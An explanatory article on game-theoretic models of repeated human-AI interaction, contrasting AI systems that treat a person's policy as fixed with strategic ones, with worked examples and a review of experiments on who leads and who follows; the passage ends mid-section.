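# Naive and strategic agents in repeated human-AI games: what follows when an AI models the human's policy as fixed

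## What an AI holds fixed when it models a person

In a repeated game, the same players face the same kind of choice many times, and each can see what happened in earlier rounds. Many interactions between people and AI systems have this form. A video platform recommends clips to the same viewer every evening, a ride-hailing app offers trips to the same driver, and a coding assistant works with the same programmer for months. The AI does better if it can predict what the person will do, so its designers either give it a model of the person or have it learn one.

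In the simplest model, the person's policy is a fixed part of the environment. The person may be hard to predict, and may even act at random, but their policy does not depend on which AI they face. An AI that plans on this basis is naive, in the sense used in research on learning in games. A strategic AI takes into account that people may change their policies when it changes its own. The difference matters in practice because people do adjust. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) gives the example of Uber drivers who changed which rides they accepted and cancelled after the company changed its algorithm.

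### The terms of a repeated game

In the simplest kind of repeated game, two players choose actions at the same time, each receives a payoff that depends on both actions, and then they play again. A policy is a rule that determines how a player acts, given what it has seen so far. "Cooperate every time" is a policy, and so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

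Players usually care less about later rounds than about the present one. A discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, expresses this: a point that arrives *t* rounds from now counts for δ^*t* points today. With δ = 0.9, a steady 3 points a round is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. (One can also read the factor as a one-in-ten chance, after every round, that the relationship ends.) Write π for the AI's policy, σ for the person's, and *r* for the AI's payoff in a round. The AI's expected total is then

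V(π, σ) = E[ r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + … ].

A best response to σ is a policy π that maximizes V(π, σ). When each player's policy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and neither player can gain by changing alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a policy first, knowing that the follower will see it and best-respond. Being able to commit can help the leader a good deal. For example, customers can't haggle down a shop's prices if the shop has committed to them.

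The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The numbers below give the AI's payoff first and the person's second.

| | Person cooperates | Person defects |
|---|---|---|
| AI cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| AI defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Repetition changes this because each player can reward or punish the other in later rounds. When the players are patient, many pairs of policies are Nash equilibria, including some that lead to permanent mutual defection and others that lead to permanent mutual cooperation.

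### Naive and strategic choice

Let σ̂ be the AI's estimate of the person's policy, and let σ(π) be the policy that the person ends up with when the AI follows π. The two kinds of AI solve different problems:

- naive: choose π to maximise V(π, σ̂), with σ̂ constant;
- strategic: choose π to maximise V(π, σ(π)).

Calling the estimate σ̂ "constant" means that the AI uses the same σ̂ to evaluate every policy it might adopt. The AI can still expect the person's actions to vary, because σ̂ can involve chance and can include reactions to the AI's moves.

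Suppose, to see what the naive AI leaves out, that both policies are dials that the players can turn smoothly (how often to offer a discount, say, and how often to hold out for one). Turning the AI's dial a little changes its total by

dV/dπ = ∂V/∂π + (∂V/∂σ) · (dσ/dπ).

A naive AI computes only ∂V/∂π. It omits a product that is zero if the AI's payoff does not depend on the person's policy, or if the person's policy does not change in response to the AI's. A route planner loses nothing by being naive if its driver follows every instruction regardless. But being naive hurts a shop whose algorithm sends a voucher to everyone who abandons a shopping basket, because customers notice and start abandoning baskets to get vouchers.

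Refitting σ̂ every night does not make an AI strategic either. It will track the customers' new habits accurately but still evaluate tomorrow's policy as though those habits will not change. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) separates tracking change from anticipating it, sorting learning algorithms by how they cope with an opponent who changes. Its scale starts with "ignore" and "forget" (give old observations less weight) and only later reaches algorithms that model the opponent's reasoning.

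In machine learning, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a naive learner as one that picks new parameters θ¹ for its policy to maximise V¹(θ¹, θ²), with the other player's parameters θ² held at their current values. If both players learn this way, each plans against a policy that is out of date once both have updated. The paper's alternative, LOLA, maximises V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² is the step that a naive opponent is about to take. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applies the term "naive" to agents built on language models. These naive learners see the last round's moves before they choose, so they can respond to what the opponent just did, but they ignore how the opponent's policy changes from one twenty-round episode to the next.

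Cen and colleagues also use the term "naive user", but more narrowly, for someone who takes whatever gives the highest payoff right now and so is short-sighted as well as naive. Someone who knows that the other player follows tit-for-tat, and who takes that rule as given, is naive in the wider sense but may still plan many rounds ahead. A player who cared only about the current round would defect against tit-for-tat even with perfect knowledge of it, since defecting against a cooperator yields 5 and cooperating yields 3.

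### Four models of the person

Consider a driver on a ride-hailing app, and what the app's designers might take as constant about her.

They might record only that she accepts 80 per cent of the trips she sees. This is a model of fixed action frequencies, in which σ̂ is a single set of probabilities that stays the same in every round, whatever the app did before. In fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 that Albrecht and Stone (2017) describe in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, each player models the other this way, using the share of past rounds in which the other took each action. If only the person's actions link the rounds, an AI with a frequency model has no reason to plan ahead, because under this model its actions cannot change what the person does later, so it picks the best action for the current round each time.

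The driver might instead decline the next offer whenever she has had two poor fares in a row. A designer can model this as a fixed reactive rule, a policy that responds to the other player's past moves, as tit-for-tat does. Albrecht and Stone report work in which an agent models the other player as a finite automaton, which has a few internal states and transitions between them, and learns the transitions during play. The AI now has to plan ahead, because today's offer affects which state the driver will be in tomorrow. Learning such an automaton from observed behaviour is NP-complete, even approximately, so no known method is fast in every case.

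Over several weeks, the driver may learn which neighbourhoods pay well and change her rule for accepting trips. The designers can still hold fixed her learning rule, the procedure by which she revises her policy from experience. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) uses simulations to compare two AI assistants for people who are still learning which of several options gives the highest reward. One assistant models the learning, and the other assumes that the person already knows the options and only makes occasional mistakes. Modelling the learning helped most of the simulated learners, while ignoring it could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

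Finally, she may change which trips she accepts after reading on a drivers' forum that the app has stopped penalising cancellations, even before she has seen a new offer. The cause of that change would not appear in any record of past moves. Her policy is a response to the AI's policy, σ(π), so a designer who wants to predict it has to know how she would respond to policies the app has never used.

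Mathematically, a learning rule can be treated as a reactive rule with a very long memory, because it maps everything a person has seen to what they do next. Foerster and colleagues remark that learning agents in effect correspond to policies with unbounded memory. In practice, the two kinds of rule differ in how much the AI has to keep track of. A policy chosen in response to the AI's policy differs from both, because even the person's first action can depend on π.

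The assumption that people are fixed can be true at one level and false at another. Someone who always plays tit-for-tat has a fixed reactive rule, but how often they cooperate can range from 100 per cent to nearly zero, depending on whom they play against. A steady learner has no fixed short-memory reactive rule but may have a fixed learning rule. Whether an AI is naive or strategic depends on which level it treats as fixed. It is naive if it models the person with a fixed frequency of cooperation or a fixed reactive rule, even when the rule is exactly right. It is strategic about the person's policy if it models how they learn, though it still treats their way of learning as constant.

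Researchers often hold what the person wants fixed even when they let everything else change. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulate people whose actions change as they learn, while a fixed formula from prospect theory governs how they value outcomes. In a typical setting of the formula, a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, model a person and an assistant who both learn. The person's preferences may differ from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot affect it. They also prove that an assistant cannot in general learn to help optimally if an adversary picks each new preference based on earlier rounds, which suggests that even a theory in which both sides learn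 may need to hold something fixed.

### The prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat

The payoffs in the table above show how much an AI can lose through its choice of model of the person. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the person plays tit-for-tat.

Start with an AI that models action frequencies. It estimates *p*, the share of rounds in which the person cooperates. If it defects, it expects 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* in a round; if it cooperates, 3*p*. Defection is ahead by 1 + *p*, and this is positive for every *p*. No evidence about how often people cooperate, however encouraging, can ever lead this AI to cooperate. It defects from the start, takes 5 in the first round while the person is still friendly, and gets 1 in every round after that:

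5 + 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 5 + 9 = 14.

After twenty rounds, the person has cooperated once and defected nineteen times. The AI's estimate of *p*, the probability that the person cooperates, has fallen to 0.05. Its forecasts are nearly always right, so an engineer who checked the model only for predictive accuracy would pass it. But the person was willing to cooperate in all twenty rounds and defected in nineteen because the AI had defected.

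An AI that models the reactive rule sees a different problem, in which its own last move determines what the person does next. It can compare plans:

| The AI's plan | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Cooperate always | 30 |
| Defect once, then cooperate for good | 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3 |
| Defect and cooperate by turns | 5/(1 − 0.81) = 26.3 |
| Defect always | 14 |

Permanent cooperation is the best response, and the AI and the person each earn 30. It is only slightly better for the AI than a single defection, and the advantage depends on how much the AI values future payoffs. With a discount factor below two thirds, the AI would do better to defect at least some of the time, even though it knows the person's rule perfectly.

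This AI is still naive because it takes the person's tit-for-tat policy as given. That has caused no error so far, since the person happens to play tit-for-tat.

Suppose the person works out that the AI learns whatever rule she follows and then best-responds to it. She can then demand more by adopting a policy of cooperating twice and defecting once, over and over, for as long as the AI always cooperates. If the AI ever defects, she will defect for good.

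The AI models this rule correctly too. If it always cooperates, its payoffs repeat 3, 3, 0, which at this discount factor are worth (3 + 2.7)/(1 − 0.729), or about 21. If it defects at the outset, it gets 5 and then 1 in every later round, which is again worth 14. The AI has the most reason to defect in the round when she defects and it is due to get nothing. Retaliating then is worth 1 + 9 = 10, while cooperating is worth 0.9 × 21, or about 19. So the AI cooperates in every round, and her payoffs repeat 3, 3, 5, for a discounted total of about 36.

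| Who plays what | AI's total | Person's total |
|---|---|---|
| AI models frequencies; person plays tit-for-tat | 14 | 9 |
| AI models the reactive rule; person plays tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 |
| AI models the reactive rule; person has designed the rule for this AI | 21 | 36 |

Every prediction the AI makes in the last case is accurate, and its policy is a true best response. Its payoff still drops from 30 to 21, because she chose the rule knowing that the AI would go along with it. This makes her the Stackelberg leader and the AI the follower, although nobody assigned those roles.

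A strategic AI would consider what rule the human would have chosen if its policy had been to refuse lopsided deals. This can help the AI only if she can find out, or learn from experience, that it refuses them, because then she has a reason not to propose one. Otherwise, the AI loses points by refusing and she learns nothing.

### Where designers use the fixed-human model

Much of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, assumes a Markov decision process. This model has one decision-maker, the AI, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the AI acts in the current one. Its counterpart for several players is the Markov game, where the next state depends on everybody's actions and each player's total reward depends on everybody's policy. The natural way to reduce a Markov game to a Markov decision process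 is to include the other players' behaviour in the transition function. *AvE* (2020), a method for assisting people whose goals the AI does not know, does this explicitly. The assistant does not know the human's policy either, so it treats the human's actions as changes of state in the environment. Other systems do this by default. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues observe that some basic reinforcement-learning methods ignore other agents and treat changes in their behaviour as random fluctuation.

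A second approach is to learn a model of the person from data and then hold that model fixed. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, set a pattern for this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to deliver soups without getting in each other's way. They recorded about sixteen games between pairs of people in each kitchen layout and used them to train a "behaviour clone", a network that predicts which action a person would take in a given state. They then trained an AI partner as though it were the only agent, treating the clone's choices as part of the environment's dynamics.

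The rival approach at the time was self-play, where the AI trains with copies of itself and so is in effect trained to play with people who play like it. In simulation, with a separately trained model standing in for the human, partners trained with a frozen clone did far better than self-play partners. With real people the advantage was smaller, but it held in most layouts. This is good evidence that a rough fixed model of a person works better than assuming that people are optimal or that they resemble the AI, but it doesn't show that people's policies are fixed. The clone was built from recordings of people playing with people, which could not capture how their play changes when the other cook is a machine.

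Some clones also got stuck repeating an action that had no effect, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made stuck clones make a random move. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares the movements of such clones with those of the people behind the data in three of the layouts, and finds that the clones do not cover the full range of human play. A ranking of AI partners by how well they play with clones may therefore not hold for people. *BCR-DRL* (2024) still relies on human-cloned models for its *Overcooked* experiments.

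*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious use of the same idea in assistance games, where a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows, and the AI has to infer it from what the person does. The game is set in an environment based on Minecraft, where the goal is a house and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. *AssistanceZero* fixes a human policy and then looks for the assistant's best response to it. Shah and colleagues had already proved that this search is equivalent to a problem with a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. In this game, the unseen part is the plan of the house.

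The fixed policy came from eighteen recorded sessions with five people. The person built alone in half of the sessions and had help from an experienced player in the other half. Laidlaw and colleagues trained clones on these recordings and combined them with a planning algorithm, so that the simulated person acted like the people in the data and finished the house at a human pace. Clones that used earlier moves predicted people better than clones that used only the present state, so even in this cooperative setting, a set of probabilities for each state did not fully describe how people acted.

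With the resulting assistant, human participants needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. But the conditions were favorable, because the participant and the assistant were working toward the same house and participants had nothing to gain by steering the AI. Each participant also had only one building session with each assistant, after one practice run, which left little time to form habits around it.

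In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had open-weight language models play repeated two-action games against an opponent that had no memory and drew every move from the same fixed probabilities. They tested how well the models had inferred those probabilities by asking the models directly and by fitting linear predictors to their internal activations. The activations yielded better estimates than the models' own statements. They had told the models in the prompt that players may adapt their strategies, although this opponent never did.

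*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* reports a related contest at rock-paper-scissors. People and frontier language models each played opponents with fixed, exploitable strategies, and the frontier models spotted the patterns faster. The opponents in both studies were programs. Holding their strategies fixed is sensible because it gives researchers a right answer to score against, but it also means that a player is always right to assume a fixed opponent. A high score therefore shows that a model is good at finding a pattern, but not how it would treat a person who was also looking for patterns in the model's play.

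### Why designers choose it

The main attraction of treating a person's policy as fixed is that it turns a game into an ordinary decision problem, for which engineers have decades of algorithms and theorems about when they work. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that most of the results for a single learner no longer hold once two or more learners share an environment. Albrecht and Stone say early researchers assumed fixed behaviour for much the same reason, to avoid the added work of tracking and predicting change.

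Treating the person's policy as fixed can greatly reduce the computation needed. In the assistance game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the person's policy maps each possible preference to an action, and the assistant's policy maps each human action to a reply. With *N* preferences, *M*_H human actions and *M*_A replies, there are (*M*_H)^*N* × (*M*_A)^(*M*_H) pairs of policies, or 10²⁰ if there are ten of each. If the person's policy is fixed and the assistant knows it, along with how common each preference is and what each outcome is worth, the assistant can find the best of ten replies to each of the ten human actions separately, which takes a hundred comparisons. Finding the best pair of policies is hard in general, even though the two players want the same thing. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient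 algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best pair's reward with losses from learning that become negligible over time.

A company that has run a service for years has logs of what its users did, and it can estimate a fixed policy from those logs with standard supervised learning. This is justified if a person's response depends on what the system shows them and not on the algorithm that chose it, an assumption Cen and colleagues call exogeneity. Under this assumption, the company can use old logs to evaluate an algorithm it has not yet released, at least for the kinds of offers that the logs cover.

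Estimating σ(π) requires much more. Logs gathered under one algorithm show how people behave under that algorithm, which is one point on the function. To learn the function's shape from experience, the company has to run different algorithms on real users and wait long enough for them to notice and adjust, and some of them will get worse service in the meantime.

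## Where play settles when the AI treats the person as fixed

A naive AI that improves its policy in small steps follows ∂V/∂π and omits the term for its effect on the person, (∂V/∂σ) · (dσ/dπ). It stops adjusting when ∂V/∂π reaches zero. The omitted term is usually nonzero at that point, so the AI could still do better, but it can't detect this from ∂V/∂π alone.

Where play settles also depends on what the person does. If the person is naive as well and both players keep adjusting, play can settle at a Nash equilibrium. But if the AI re-optimises so quickly that it responds to each of the person's moves almost at once, the person may notice and start choosing moves based on how the AI will respond. The person is then the leader in a Stackelberg game and the AI is the follower.

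In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) tested these predictions on people, using a game that can be solved by hand. They published the work under the same title in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025. The cost functions and test statistics below come from the 2023 preprint.

### A game with one number each

Each player controls one number. The person sets *h* by moving a cursor from side to side, and a machine sets *m*. Both want a low cost, so an improvement is now a step down:

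c_H(h, m) = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125 for the person;

c_M(h, m) = ½m² + h² − hm for the machine.

The machine's cost has its minimum, zero, when *h* and *m* are both 0. The person's cost is zero at *h* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.7. The players prefer similar values of *h*, but the person prefers a much higher *m* than the machine does.

Suppose both players are naive. If the machine holds *h* constant, its derivative is ∂c_M/∂m = m − h, so its best reply is to copy the person by setting m = h. If the person holds *m* constant, her derivative is h − m/3 + 2/15, so her best reply is h = m/3 − 2/15. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2, the Nash equilibrium. If each player takes small steps down their own partial derivative, they will reach it from any starting point, because the matrix governing their joint movement, with rows (1, −1/3) and (−1, 1), has two positive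 eigenvalues, about 1.58 and 0.42. Not every game converges this way. Chasnov (2024) notes in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality* that when several learners share an environment, their algorithms can cycle without ever settling.

At the Nash point the machine's partial derivative is zero, and a naive machine has no reason to move. But the person's best reply rises by 1/3 for every unit that *m* rises. Adding the missing term gives the full derivative

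(m − h) + (2h − m) × 1/3,

which at the Nash point is 0 − 0.2/3, or about −0.067. The machine could lower its cost by raising *m* and waiting for the person to adjust. The full derivative reaches zero at m = −0.08, where the person's best reply is h = −0.16. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the machine as leader. (Chasnov and colleagues do not list it, but it follows directly from their cost functions.) The machine's cost drops from 0.020 to 0.016, so in this game the missing term was worth a fifth of its cost.

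The person also has a missing term, and hers is larger. At the Nash point, her cost falls by 0.32 for each unit that *m* rises. If the machine copies her at once, a small increase in *h* raises *m* by the same amount and lowers her cost. Substituting m = h into her cost gives 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. When she moves there and the machine matches her, her cost drops from 0.144 to 0.080.

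Being led leaves this machine no worse off than at the Nash equilibrium. As long as it copies the person, its cost is ½h², which is the same at 0.2 as at −0.2. The two costs match because of the game's coefficients, which Chasnov and colleagues chose to place the equilibria at convenient, well-separated points. A naive follower can lose in other games, as the AI did in the prisoner's dilemma when the person designed a rule to exploit it.

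### When the machine chooses a rule

A machine that always copies the person is following a rule, m = h. It could follow a steeper or a flatter one, m = Lh, where *L* is the slope. A person who faces a slope of *L* does best by choosing

h = (22L − 10)/(35L² − 50L + 75),

which is 0.2 when L = 1, as before. There are two natural ways for the machine to pick *L*, and they lead to very different places.

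One approach is for the machine to estimate how the person reacts and then optimise against that estimate. Suppose the machine shifts its rule up slightly, to *m* = *h* + δ. The person's best reply, *h*, falls from 0.2 to 0.2 − δ/6, while *m* rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 5δ/6. The person's action therefore falls by 0.2 for each unit the machine's action rises. This ratio, −0.2, is the machine's conjecture, its estimate of how the person's action changes when its own changes.

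The machine now assumes the person will always stay on the line *h* = 0.24 − 0.2*m*, and minimises its cost along that line. This gives a rule with slope 7/6. The machine predicts that its cost will fall from 0.0200 to about 0.0195, but it rises to 0.0305 because the line was only right for the old slope. With the new slope, raising *h* increases *m* by more than before, which benefits the person, so the person raises *h* to about 0.244.

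If the machine measures again, it gets a new conjecture, about −0.35, and an even steeper rule. The slope after each round is (9L + 5)/(2L + 10), where *L* is the previous slope, and over repeated rounds it converges to (√41 − 1)/4, or about 1.35. At that slope, each player's conjecture about the other is correct and each player's rule is optimal given that conjecture. Economists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. Play settles at h ≈ 0.276 and m ≈ 0.373, and the machine's cost is about 0.043, more than double what it was when the machine copied the person.

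This machine adds back the missing term for how the person's action responds to its own action, but it still treats the person's policy (the line) as fixed while it changes its own policy (the slope). Because the line depends on the slope, the machine is still naive in the sense that matters here. In this game, it would have done better if it had also ignored how the person's action responds to its own.

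The machine can instead choose its slope based on where it will lead the person. The machine's cost is lowest when *h* and *m* are both 0. At that point, the person's cost rises by 2/15 for each unit of *h* and falls by 22/75 for each unit of *m*. If *m* rises by 5/11 for each unit of *h*, the two effects cancel, and the person can't lower their cost by changing *h* in either direction. So the rule m = (5/11)h brings the person to h = 0, and the machine's cost is zero. This is called a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower, whereas an ordinary Stackelberg leader commits to an action.

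The machine has to stick to this rule even when the rule does not give its best reply. For example, if the person moved to 0.2, the machine's best reply would also be 0.2, but the rule gives about 0.09. If the machine matched the person's move instead, it would soon be back to following.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
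| Machine leads in actions | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | about 0.276 | about 0.373 | about 0.060 | about 0.043 |
| Machine chooses its slope | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The costs in the table are calculated from the two cost functions. Every alternative is better for the person than Nash, including the one where the machine reaches its minimum cost. The machine does worse than Nash only with consistent conjectures. This ranking is not general, since other coefficients would give other orders. More generally, two players who each treat the other as fixed can both end up with higher costs than necessary, and modelling the other player a little better does not guarantee a better result.

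### What people did

Chasnov and colleagues recruited people online and told them only to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height showed the person's current cost. Participants could not see the machine's number, and neither player had information about the other's cost function. The researchers ran three experiments, each with 20 new people and a different learning procedure for the machine.

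The first experiment varied the machine's speed, α. Sixty times a second, the machine moved its number m towards the person's number h, to (1 − α)m + αh. This is gradient descent on the machine's own cost with h held constant, so the machine was naive throughout. The experiment used seven values of α: 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. If the person kept the cursor still, the machine would take about four seconds to close half the gap at α = 0.003, and about a tenth of a second at α = 0.1. At α = 1 it copied the person's number at every update. Each participant played two 40-second trials at each speed, in random order.

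As the machine got faster at pursuing its own objective, play moved from the Nash point to the human-led point. At the slowest setting, people's actions did not differ significantly from the Nash prediction (P = 0.20) but differed clearly from the human-led one. At the fastest setting, their actions did not differ significantly from the human-led prediction (P = 0.49) but were far from the Nash one. The value of the person's cost function also fell as the machine got faster.

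This result depends on both the machine's speed and how people look for a smaller bar. The researchers point out that if both players had followed their partial derivatives, changing how fast one of them moved would not have changed where play settled. But someone who nudges the cursor and watches the bar sees the combined effect of their own move and the machine's response. If the machine responds within a fraction of a second, they are measuring the full derivative, including the term that the partial derivative leaves out, whether or not they know there is a machine. In simulations, a model person who tried small changes and adjusted more slowly than the machine also moved from one equilibrium to the other. So a person can become the leader without reasoning strategically, just by experimenting patiently against something that reacts quickly.

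The result at α = 0 does not show that two learners will find the Nash equilibrium together. The researchers fixed the machine's number at −0.2, its Nash value, so participants only had to find the best reply to a constant. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) provides better evidence on this question. Pairs of people played the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game through physical movement, and they mostly settled on Nash solutions. When one person played both sides, using one hand for each, they found cooperative solutions.

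In the second experiment, the machine formed a conjecture, an estimate of how the person's action changed with its own. It ran pairs of 20-second trials that differed only by a small constant added to its rule, and divided the change in the person's median action by the change in its own. It then adopted the best slope given that estimate, and repeated the process for ten rounds in all. The machine's estimates did not differ significantly from the theoretical values in any round. By the end, both players' slopes differed significantly from those at the human-led point but not from those at the consistent-conjectures point. Their actions had also moved away from the human-led point, but they stopped significantly short of the consistent-conjectures point (P = 0.02). The change helped the people and hurt the machine, as predicted.

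The third experiment gave the machine a more direct method. In each pair of trials, it tried two slightly different slopes, compared the costs it incurred, and moved its slope towards the one with the lower cost. The machine had no model of the person, but it picked up the missing term from experience because the cost it measured already included the effect of the person's reaction. From the human-led point, play moved significantly towards the machine's optimum. At the end, neither people's actions nor the machine's cost differed significantly from the prediction (P = 0.07 for both), though the machine's slope was still significantly too steep.

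The "not significantly different" result deserves some suspicion because the average action was still about 0.7 standard deviations from the machine's optimum, a sizeable gap. The test statistics printed for this experiment also fit a sample of about ten people, although the paper gives 20. A *t* value of 2.1 corresponds to a P-value of 0.07 with nine degrees of freedom, but with the stated nineteen it would be about 0.05, which is borderline. Play clearly moved toward the machine's optimum, but this test alone would be weak evidence that play reached it.

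When the researchers repeated the experiment with a flat starting rule (L = 0) and 20 more people, the middle half of participants' actions included the machine's optimum from the fifth round onwards. In another experiment, with 18 people, they moved the optimum to each of nine nearby positions. Play followed it, and the middle half of actions included the new optimum in the last three rounds. Versions of all three experiments with cost functions of a quite different shape produced the same shifts.

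The experiments support the theory only for people who respond well to the machine's current rule without reasoning about how that rule changes. Chasnov and colleagues note that people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about those changes, but report no sign that anyone did. Participants seem to have had little chance to do so, since they could not see the machine, trials lasted 20 or 40 seconds, and a whole session took 10 to 14 minutes. Everyone received a flat two dollars, so they had no financial incentive to perform better. The actions were one-dimensional, and Chasnov explains in his thesis that the team chose the game so that each learning algorithm would have a single stable equilibrium to converge to. Real interactions between people and AI systems often have several stable equilibria, and this kind of theory is much less able to predict which one the players will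 reach.

### What the screen shows the person

If people lead by noticing how the machine responds, what they can see should affect who leads. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, using a similar game in which each player controlled two numbers. One group of 30 saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Another 30 saw a small heat map around the cursor, a seven-by-seven grid of dots whose shades showed the cost at nearby positions.

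With the circle, the earlier pattern appeared again. A slow AI left people near the Nash point, and a fast one brought them near the human-led point. With the heat map the pattern was similar, but the actions shifted towards the Nash point overall.

The heat map gives people more information, but it shows the cost of nearby positions on the assumption that the AI's numbers stay where they are. It reflects only the person's partial derivative and omits the term for the AI's response, so people who trusted it were acting as naive players. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the map more when the AI was slow, because its forecasts then came true. When the AI was fast, a light-coloured dot would change colour before they reached it, so they may have gone back to watching the cost at the cursor.

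Designers of real systems make similar choices. A pricing tool for sellers might show how today's sales would change at a slightly different price, with the platform's ranking algorithm held constant. Sellers who rely on that display will tend towards the Nash outcome, even if they could do better by learning how the ranking responds.

The AI's own cost in these experiments followed a U-shape as its adaptation speed varied. With the circle display, it was lowest, close to zero, at the middle speed, α = 0.01, and higher when the AI was slower or faster. This is mostly because the AI's ideal point was halfway between the Nash point and the human-led point, so play passed near it on the way from one to the other. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that adapting faster is better for the AI.

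Isa and colleagues also simulated a much larger game, in which a simulated person set 64 numbers and the AI set 128. Play settled at the Nash equilibrium when the AI was slow and at the human-led point when it was fast. This makes it less likely that the pattern is limited to one or two dimensions, although real people may lack the patience to experiment across 64 dimensions as the simulated person did.

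### Retraining until nothing changes

A company usually trains a model on recent data, releases it, then collects new data and trains it again, rather than adjusting it 60 times a second. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) works out where this process leads when the model's predictions influence the behaviour it predicts. For instance, a forecast of which roads will be clear sends drivers onto those roads.

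Write θ for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that people generate once the model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on a data point *z*. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two targets:

- θ_S is performatively stable if it minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ_S);
- θ_O is performatively optimal if it minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ).

A stable model is the best model for the data that it brings about, so the company has no reason to change it when it retrains. A different model might still do better on the data that it would bring about. Stability compares models on the same data, while optimality judges each model on the data that it would itself produce. These are the naive and strategic problems, respectively, with a population in place of one person.

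The quadratic game shows the gap between the stable point and the optimal point. Let θ be the machine's number *m*, and suppose that after each release the person settles on her best reply, m/3 − 2/15. The machine then retrains by copying her. If it starts at 0, it moves to −0.133, −0.178 and −0.193, and converges to the stable point at −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium. The optimal point is m = −0.08, which the machine would choose if it led. Retraining left the machine farther from the optimum, from 0.08 above it to 0.12 below it, even though each new model was the best fit to the latest data.

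Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if people's behaviour is not too sensitive to the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data move when the model moves, γ measures how sharply the loss curves as the model's settings change, and β measures how quickly the loss's gradient can change. The quadratic game meets this condition, since ε is 1/3 and γ/β is 1. Under related assumptions, they also bound the distance between a stable point and an optimal one by a multiple of ε, so a company that treats people as fixed will end up close to the best it could do if they hardly react. The bound grows as people become more responsive, and once ε reaches γ/β, retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge.

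### How often each side updates

In the retraining example, the person finished adjusting before the machine changed again. At the fast settings in the speed experiment, the machine finished first. Both machines used the same naive calculation, but the difference in timing was enough to make one settle at −0.2 and the other at 0.2.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar, Sastry and Jordan, 2021) studies institutions that score people, such as lenders, whose applicants adjust their behaviour to get a better score. Earlier work had generally assumed that the institution leads, because it publishes a rule and the applicants respond to it. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time and showed that the order of play depends on how often each side updates relative to the other. An institution that updates much faster than the applicants becomes the follower.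 By choosing how often to update, it can steer play towards a Stackelberg equilibrium with either side in the lead. In some standard learning problems, both sides were better off when the applicants led and the institution followed.

For a company with a naive AI, the retraining schedule is therefore a strategic decision, even if the engineers set it for convenience. Frequent retraining keeps the model's predictions accurate, but it can also make the company the follower. If drivers take weeks to change their habits and the model updates nightly, the drivers see the model's response to everything they try. Retraining twice a year would give them time to adjust to each version. Slower retraining alone does not make the AI a leader in the full sense, because a naive AI that updates slowly will still drift to the stable point. To lead, the company must also choose each version with people's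 response in mind.

How much one person can influence the AI as the leader depends on how much it learns from them individually. A user can strongly shape an assistant that adapts only to them, but has little effect on a model trained on millions of people. To influence that model, many people would have to change their behavior in the same way, either by coordinating or because they all face the same incentives.

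### Wrong models that fit the data

Once play has settled, a naive AI still wrongly assumes that the person would do the same thing whatever the AI did. More data often won't correct this error, and economists have two concepts that explain why.

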